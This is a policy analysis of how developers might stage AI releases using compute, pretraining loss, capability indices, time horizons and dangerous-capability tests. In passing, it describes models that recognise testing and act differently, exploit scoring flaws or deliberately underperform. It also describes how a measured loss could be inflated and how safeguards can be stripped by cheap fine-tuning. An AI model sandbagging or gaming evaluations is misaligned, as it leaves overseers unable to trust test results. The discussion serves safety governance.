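One way to adjust for better training methods is to use effective compute, the amount of compute that a fixed reference recipe would have needed to produce an equally good model. If the reference recipe reaches some score with 10²⁶ operations and a newer recipe reaches the same score with 2 × 10²⁵, the newer model has an effective compute of 10²⁶ and its recipe is five times as efficient.

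*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed his order in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in December 2026. Across the full range, the reduction would be between 7-fold and 190-fold. A fixed threshold on raw compute therefore becomes more permissive every year, at a rate that is quite uncertain.

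Effective compute would fix this drift, but a developer can't calculate it from the hardware alone. The developer has to measure the new model's loss or test scores, then estimate how much compute the reference recipe would have needed to match them. The estimate also depends on which test is used, because a new method may help with mathematics but not with the recall of obscure facts. Effective compute is therefore a capability measurement expressed in operations, and it lacks raw compute's main advantage of being known before there is a model to test.

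Anthropic used effective compute in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for testing and protecting its models. The policy called for a new full assessment after either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. The second trigger makes sense only if effective compute does not always reflect such improvements.

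### Why equal loss suggests equal ability

If someone has to measure the model anyway, loss is an obvious choice, because predicting text well draws on almost everything a model can do. A model has to be able to add to give a high probability to the number that ends a worked sum, and it has to follow what a program is doing to predict the next line. In practice, models trained on the same text seem to pick up skills in much the same order, although two models could in principle reach the same average loss differently, one through facts and the other through reasoning.

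In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2023) studied OPT, a family of models from Meta with up to 175 billion parameters, and found that perplexity predicted performance on 74 multiple-choice tasks well, regardless of model size. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the idea more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them on twelve benchmarks repeatedly during training. When they plotted scores against loss, the three sizes fell on nearly the same curve. On some benchmarks, including MMLU, all three did no better than guessing until their loss fell below about 2.2.

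Both results hold the training text fixed. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared about 30 public models from different developers by their loss per character on new text. Average benchmark scores fell almost linearly as loss rose, with a correlation of around −0.95.

Pretraining loss does not always predict how well a model does on later tasks. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) found that larger models did better on these tasks at the same loss, after training on simplified data until the loss could hardly fall further. Frontier models are far from that point, so this effect matters less for them than what happens after pretraining.

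### OpenAI's loss record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that developers should use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. The figures cover 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unpublished text from OpenAI's codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token.

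METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Cotra and Denain report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that the factor ranges from four to ten depending on how one fits the trend.

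The acceleration matters for placing a boundary. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. The loss would take about five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the new rate, and almost three years at the old one.

Researchers disagree about why the line steepened. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, so the steep part is a recovery and may not last. Toby Ord worries that the shape is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but, because the test text is small, doesn't rule it out. Anthropic has since published its own curve, which METR thinks also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly.

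General capability scores show no matching break. According to Techkoll, METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use the tokens they write before answering. This skill raises benchmark scores, but pretraining loss does not measure it. If this is right, a boundary based on loss would have slowed OpenAI at different times than one based on test scores.

### Comparing loss between developers

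A developer can rank its own models by loss on any suitable text, as long as it uses the same text and method for each. A rule for several developers must also account for tokenization, because loss is an average per token and developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, with negative log probabilities that add up to 200 for each. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 300, their losses are 0.80 and 0.67, and the lower loss would put the second model beyond Pachocki's window.

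Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any limit. Dividing by characters instead of tokens fixes the problem, and people at OpenAI quickly answered that the adjustment would be easy. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that OpenAI's graph may not correct for this.

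The choice of text for measuring loss is harder to settle. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two loss curves but not the levels. A shared public text would solve that, but only until it entered a developer's training data. Measuring loss on code may also make recent models look better than they are, because they train on more of it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested this on open-weight models with code, web text and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three kinds of text gave closely related losses, and the choice among them made little difference to his results.

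### What loss misses

Pretraining loss describes the base model, before it has learned to reason at length or use tools. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), sees this as a drawback of using loss for limits, but calls loss an excellent research tool. The table shows four OpenAI models' scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

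| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher on the index. o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with the same loss, because OpenAI had trained it to reason. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the index scores come from tests with varying settings. That variation is unlikely to explain the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3.

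Measuring loss again after post-training wouldn't show how much capability it added. A chat model is no longer optimized to continue arbitrary text, and writing out its reasoning doesn't lower a model's loss, according to overfeed.news' summary of OpenAI's post. Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers. Alibaba's and DeepSeek's versions of Qwen2.5-32B have the same pretraining loss because they share a base model, despite the gap in their scores.

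Ivanov estimated how quickly this makes a loss limit outdated. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and predicted their scores on Epoch AI's capability index from base-model loss and release date. Together, these explained 90 percent of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. A cap on loss would thus at most halve the pace of progress, though the margin of error for that reduction runs from a quarter to two-thirds. The effect could be weaker in practice, since developers would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't restrict. Loss is therefore a more stable standard than parameter count, but it still shifts over time.

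A developer could also raise the measured loss on purpose, for example by multiplying a base model's probabilities by 0.9 and spreading the remaining 10 percent evenly over the vocabulary. The tokens would keep the same ranking, so a program that always picks the most likely token would write the same text. But the loss would rise by up to −log 0.9, or 0.105, which is almost half of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76. An auditor with access to the weights could detect and reverse this particular trick. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives, though he agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known text would be trivial.

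Kaplan also worries that a loss limit would lead an honest developer to shift its effort to reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that a model learns to pursue the wrong things. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for such training and has found evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Pachocki's proposal could address this concern, because he wants limits based on loss "and other measurements", but those would have to include tests of the finished model.

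## Capability scores and dangerous-capability tests as stage boundaries

Tests of the finished model capture the effects of post-training, distillation and tools, which parameter count, training compute and loss all miss. A developer could order its releases by a general capability score, by tests for particular harms, or by how much each model adds to what people can already download. These measures are available too late to help plan a training run, and they must still meet the same five premises as parameter count: order, spacing, relevance, stability and resistance to gaming.

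### One score from many benchmarks

A single benchmark makes a poor boundary because it separates models only for a while. Weak models all score near zero on it, and a few years later the best ones all score near 100 percent. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a capability index that can compare models even if they never took the same test. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that

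expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI illustrates the formula with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

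| Model's ability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

In the table, scores of 59 percent on WeirdML and 72 percent on ARC-AGI correspond to an ability of about 150. Suppose a model with those scores gets 20 percent on a new benchmark with the same slope as ARC-AGI. The new benchmark's difficulty is then 150 + ln(0.8/0.2)/0.21, or 156.6. Another model that was tested only on the new benchmark and scored 50 percent also has an ability of 156.6, on the same scale as every model tested on the two older benchmarks.

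Epoch AI estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, without using size, compute or release date. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a range that has a 90 percent chance of containing its true ability.

Under the formula, models with abilities of 170 and 175 would nearly saturate ARC-AGI, scoring 99.4 and 99.8 percent, a difference too small to measure reliably. The index can distinguish such models only if researchers keep adding harder benchmarks.

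ECI ranks models well when their capabilities are far apart, but a developer staging a release often has to compare models of similar capability. Epoch AI puts Inkling-Small at 150.2, with a range of 147.2 to 151.9, and the much larger Inkling at 148.7, with a range of 145.8 to 150.6. These ranges overlap, and Artificial Analysis scored Inkling one point higher than Inkling-Small, so either model could be the more capable one. The uncertainty is far greater for some models. The range for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is 17 points wide, which is more than the best models have gained per year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024 (about 14 points).

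An ECI score should represent the same level of capability next year, unlike a parameter count. But because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, new results for other models can change a model's score. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.4 in Epoch AI's data on the gap between open and closed models and 161.7 in its data on reasoning models. A release boundary at 160 would have put the model in different stages depending on which data the developer used. A rule based on ECI scores would need to specify the version of the index as well as the threshold.

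ECI also inherits the weaknesses of its benchmarks, including developers' tuning of models to particular tests. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may also publish only their best results, so it runs some tests itself and collects independent results. If a high score delayed a model's release, however, developers would have an incentive to make the model do badly. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, reports that Epoch AI uses a model's best result on each benchmark. This gives some protection against a deliberately weak test, but only if someone has also run a strong one.

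Relevance is the harder problem. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

### The length of task a model can finish

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than an index score because its unit is hours of human work. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it measures this:

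1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, most of which involve software, machine learning or cyber security. METR averages the times of the successful attempts.
2. METR gives the model tools, adjusts the setup on a small group of practice tasks, and then has the model attempt each test task six times.
3. It checks for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring.
4. It fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

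With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of 8 hours would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of 2 hours. The horizon is not the time the model itself takes, which is usually much shorter.

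METR's older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it built harder ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. A developer that set a boundary at 27 hours would hold back only the best models today, but would probably be holding back ordinary ones by the end of next year.

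The trend is better established than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation. But if the human times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, which is too imprecise for a sharp cut-off.

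Performance also depends on whether a program can check the answer. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that horizons extrapolated from ECI scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes in its internal work, at 80 percent reliability, and 41 times as long as Google's. Because he compares an extrapolation with records of messy everyday use, his result doesn't refute METR's measurements, but it suggests that a horizon in hours is a poor measure of how much unfamiliar real work a model can do alone.

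Time horizon is more relevant than ECI to long cyberattacks, which require many dependent steps, but a model can be persuasive without a long horizon. Each evaluation also takes METR about 1,000 runs and at least one or two weeks, and METR does not have the capacity to test every model. Time horizon works better as one input to a release decision than as the stage boundary.

### Testing for a particular harm

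To design a dangerous-capability test, evaluators describe who might cause a particular harm and what obstacle they face, then build safe tasks that measure whether the model removes it. They decide in advance which result would be too high. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends concentrating on "bottleneck capabilities", whose presence or absence most directly determines whether someone could carry out the harm.

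A test's result depends on elicitation, the effort put into drawing out a model's full abilities. Evaluators may need to try different instructions, give the model better tools or more time, or fine-tune it. A test with little elicitation shows only that the model can do at least what it did in the test, and someone who tries harder may get more out of the same weights.

For an open-weight model, the evaluators also have to test versions that other people could make, because a professional team can remove the model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user, from ordinary people who run the model unchanged to well-resourced groups with their own data and computing power. In a worst-case test, skilled people modify the model to be as dangerous as they can make it in a particular field, under controlled conditions, before anyone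 outside has the weights.

OpenAI published such a study in August 2025 for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it was about to release. Its researchers trained versions to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and compared them with other open and closed models. They concluded that even these versions were less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, and that the release would add little to what existing open-weight models offered. OpenAI considered this when deciding to publish the weights. The conclusion applies to the modifications the researchers tried and to the models available that month.

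In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported harmful fine-tuning results before release. There is no standard way to run these tests. Evaluators must choose the training data, learning rate and number of training steps, and could also merge the model with another or edit its parameters directly. Safeguards that withstand one of these methods often fail against another. Trying every combination would cost too much, and an attacker needs only one that works. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack with thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although collecting suitable data could be harder.

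A developer can allow for what its evaluators miss by leaving a margin:

measured capability + margin for missed capability < threshold

The margin should be wider for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues argue that such a model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower measured capability than a closed one, because nobody can monitor its users or withdraw it. They also cite evidence that the difference in dangerous capability between a model with and without its safeguards grows with scale. Size is therefore still useful for deciding how thoroughly to test a model.

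Some models also recognise when someone is testing them and may behave differently in real use. Tse and colleagues cite this, along with models that exploit flaws in the tests, as a reason for developers to test again whenever the training data, post-training, tools or form of release changes, instead of relying on old results. Fine-tuning may help with deliberate underperformance, since it trains the model to succeed at a task instead of relying on it to try, but a low score still doesn't prove that the ability is absent.

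Despite these problems, dangerous-capability tests meet the premise of relevance better than any general measure. They do less well on order, because one model may be more dangerous in biology and another in cybersecurity. A developer that needs a single order can divide each result by the threshold for that field and rank models by their highest ratio. Spacing matters less, since the developer tests each model directly and doesn't have to predict its results from the previous model's.

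A threshold stays meaningful as long as the obstacle it describes is still an obstacle. It can become too lax if criminals find other tools that complement the model, or too strict if defences improve. A developer that runs its own tests can also make a model look safe by not testing it very hard, and Casper and colleagues worry that weak testing rewards superficial safeguards. Outside evaluators would need access to the weights to check.

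### Comparing a release with what is already public

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. If an equally dangerous model is already available for download, withholding another one achieves little. Tse and colleagues would match the amount of testing to the marginal risk. A release that exceeds the best closed models would get the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, while one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation.

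Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That lag corresponds to a gap of 8 ECI points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. The four-month and seven-month figures differ partly because closed models advance in jumps, so the first closed model to match an open one often scores above it. A rule based on this gap would need to define it in either months or points.

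Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale over time. For each open-weight model, he found the first public closed model that scored at least as high and counted the days between the two releases.

| Open-weight model | Score | Lag at release | Lag on December 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 337 | 64 days | 93 days |
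| Amazon Ergo (United States) | 323 | 175 days | 177 days |

The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

Comparing a release with closed models can understate its marginal risk, because the developers of closed models keep control over how people use them. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, a closed model had offered the same general capability for two months, but no model that good could be downloaded. When Amazon released Ergo on December 1, anyone could already download Kimi, which scored higher. By general capability, only Kimi extended what people could do without supervision. A developer would still have to repeat the comparison for each kind of harm, since Ergo could be better than Kimi at something dangerous.

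The main objection to a moving baseline is that it can ratchet upward. Suppose developers agree that a new open-weight model may exceed the best existing one by 3 ECI points. After five such releases, the best open-weight model has gained 15 points, more than the frontier gains in a typical year, even though every release complied with the rule. Two developers could take turns, each using the other's latest model as the baseline for its next release. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that developers periodically review whether the accumulated change calls for a different threshold.

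A stricter reply is to add a second limit that doesn't move:

new model − best public model today ≤ step

new model − best public model on a fixed date ≤ total allowance

With a step of 3 points and a total allowance of 9, the fourth release would fail. The developers would need evidence that society could cope with more, such as better defences, before raising the allowance. In a real rule, the scores should come from dangerous-capability tests.

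Defenders of the marginal approach can answer that the second limit, once a developer has exceeded it, ignores what is already available. If a rival has already published a model 12 points above the old baseline, withholding a similar one protects almost nobody. They are right about that single release, but the rival may have justified its own release the same way. A fixed limit therefore works only if the main developers share it, whereas a developer can assess marginal risk alone.

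### Four models in four different orders

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. A developer has four unreleased models. Aster is a small model distilled for security work. Birch is a mixture-of-experts model with only 3 billion active parameters. Cedar is an older model trained on relatively little text. Dogwood is the newest and largest, and the developer removed hazardous biology from its training data. The last column gives each model's score on a test of dangerous cyber capability after worst-case fine-tuning.

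| Invented model | Total parameters | Training compute | General score | Cyber test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aster | 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 141 | 58% |
| Birch | 30B | 3.6 × 10²³ | 146 | 40% |
| Cedar | 70B | 5.9 × 10²³ | 124 | 25% |
| Dogwood | 400B | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 150 | 12% |

If the developer releases the lowest-ranked model first, each column gives a different answer:

- Parameter count: Aster, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood.
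- Training compute: Birch, Cedar, Aster, Dogwood.
- General score: Cedar, Aster, Birch, Dogwood.
- Cyber test: Dogwood, Cedar, Birch, Aster.

Staging by size would release the models in the reverse of the order given by the cyber test, so the most dangerous model would be published first. If the developer considers any model that scores above 35 percent on that test too dangerous to publish, staging by training compute would also start with a model over the limit. Staging by general score would start with Cedar, which is under the limit, but the next release would be Aster, which is over it.

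Dogwood's low cyber score is unusual for such a capable model, so the developer should first suspect poor elicitation. Even if the score is right, it covers only one kind of harm. Suppose Dogwood also scores 70 percent on a test of large-scale manipulation, where the limit is 50 percent. Its scores would then be 0.34 and 1.4 times their limits, and the developer should hold it back because of the higher ratio. Cedar would then be the best candidate for the first release, if it also passes the manipulation test.

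If a model that scores 45 percent on the cyber test is already available for download, Birch, at 40 percent, would add little in that field despite being over the limit, whereas Aster would add a lot. Whether to publish Birch then depends on how much weight the developer gives to marginal risk relative to a fixed limit.

### Two proposals for release tiers

Two recent proposals sort models by risk and assign a form of release to each level. Tse and colleagues published one in November 2026, as a joint project of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) wrote the other, *Beyond the Binary*, at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, and posted it as a preprint in February 2026.

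| Risk | Tse and colleagues | Özcan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Green zone: publish the weights | Publish the weights |
| Intermediate | Yellow zone: staged release, a hosted service or access for vetted users | Downloads for verified researchers, or a sandbox that keeps the weights private |
| High | Red zone: suspend or postpone the release | No release |

Both proposals define their tiers by risk rather than parameter count. Özcan and colleagues still consider size a rough proxy for capability. They note that some of the ten most downloaded open text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times as large as others, and argue that one set of rules shouldn't cover them all.

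Tse and colleagues classify models by residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. Their estimate combines what a modified model could do, who might use it, where people would run it, and how well society could withstand the harm. The same model can therefore be acceptable in one year and unacceptable in another. For a closed model, filters and monitoring reduce the residual risk, but they stop working once the weights are public. A model belongs in the green zone only if the risk is acceptable even for versions with their safeguards removed. The yellow zone is for models whose weights should not be published yet, because publication would end most of the controls that make their risk tolerable.

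Özcan and colleagues would let some researchers download models that the public can't. They compare this with biomedical databases such as UK Biobank, which check who applicants are and how they will protect the data. Downloading preserves more of the benefits of open weights than a hosted service does, since researchers can inspect and modify the model. But it also creates copies outside the developer's control, and a single leak would make the stage irreversible. A sandbox avoids that risk but allows less research.

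Neither document gives numerical cut-offs. Tse and colleagues take their red lines for each kind of harm from a companion framework and leave the overall verdict to judgement. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop thresholds and tests together with experts in fields such as biology. Two developers could therefore follow the same proposal honestly and classify the same model differently. A developer eager to publish also has an incentive to classify its own model as green, which is a good reason for outside review.

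### Widening access to one model

OpenAI released a different GPT-2 model at each stage, so it needed weaker versions of the largest one. A developer can instead release a single model to progressively larger groups and publish the weights last. Thinking Machines' release policy provides for roughly this approach.

Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the company cited the risk of misuse and first had vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then broadened access, including through a programming interface, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. Z.ai helped write this account, which relies on the company's own release statement. The delay didn't make the model harmless, as its attacks based on Firefox fixes later showed. The early stage could give defenders some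 time to prepare, but it couldn't prevent misuse after publication.

Stages of access are easier to order than models. As long as each group includes the previous one, later stages always give more people at least as much capability, so ordering them doesn't require measuring capability. Early access can also provide evidence about the model that is eventually released, as it did when Z.ai's partners tested the model it later published.

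Moving from hosted access to open weights is still a large step. A hosted model has filters, and its users know that the company can watch them, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how people will use the model in private. Hosted fine-tuning can narrow this gap by showing what people try to train the model to do. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a step towards open weights would generally not restrict the training data, so that the developer could observe realistic misuse. Users may also distil the hosted model before the weights are released.

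Casper and colleagues also discuss ways to add a stage between a service and open weights. In a split deployment, users run part of the model on their own machines and the developer keeps the rest on its servers. The parts must exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and users may be able to reconstruct the missing part if it is small. A second method restricts the model to approved hardware. A third encrypts the model so that it can't work without the developer's help, but this is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, smaller than the smallest GPT-2.

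### An earlier checkpoint or filtered training data

A developer that wants to publish some weights early, without building a smaller model, could first release a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. The checkpoint would have the same size and architecture as the final model, so tools that researchers built for it would also work on the later release. But a checkpoint from halfway through training may be too similar to the finished model to make a useful stage. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the loss of a model with 8 billion parameters is only 0.009 higher after 7.5 trillion tokens than after 15 trillion, while after 1 trillion tokens it is 0.054 higher.

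A copy saved before reasoning training would differ much more in capability. But reasoning training costs much less than pretraining, so a well-funded group could do it itself or use distillation instead. An early checkpoint therefore suits a short stage in which the developer studies how people use and modify it, though it is a poor way to withhold a capability for long.

Filtering the training data can make a more durable difference, as O'Brien and colleagues found for hazardous biology. A developer could publish the weights of a filtered model and keep an unfiltered one for vetted researchers.

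The developer would have to decide on this before training and pay for at least part of a second training run. The method also doesn't suit every harm. It remains unclear whether filtering could limit cyberattacks, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Its results also depend on how the filtering is done, and Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. Tse and colleagues mention newer research that confines chosen capabilities to separate modules during pretraining, so that a developer could leave those modules out of the published weights. That might one day produce both versions from a single training run, but researchers have shown it only at small scale.
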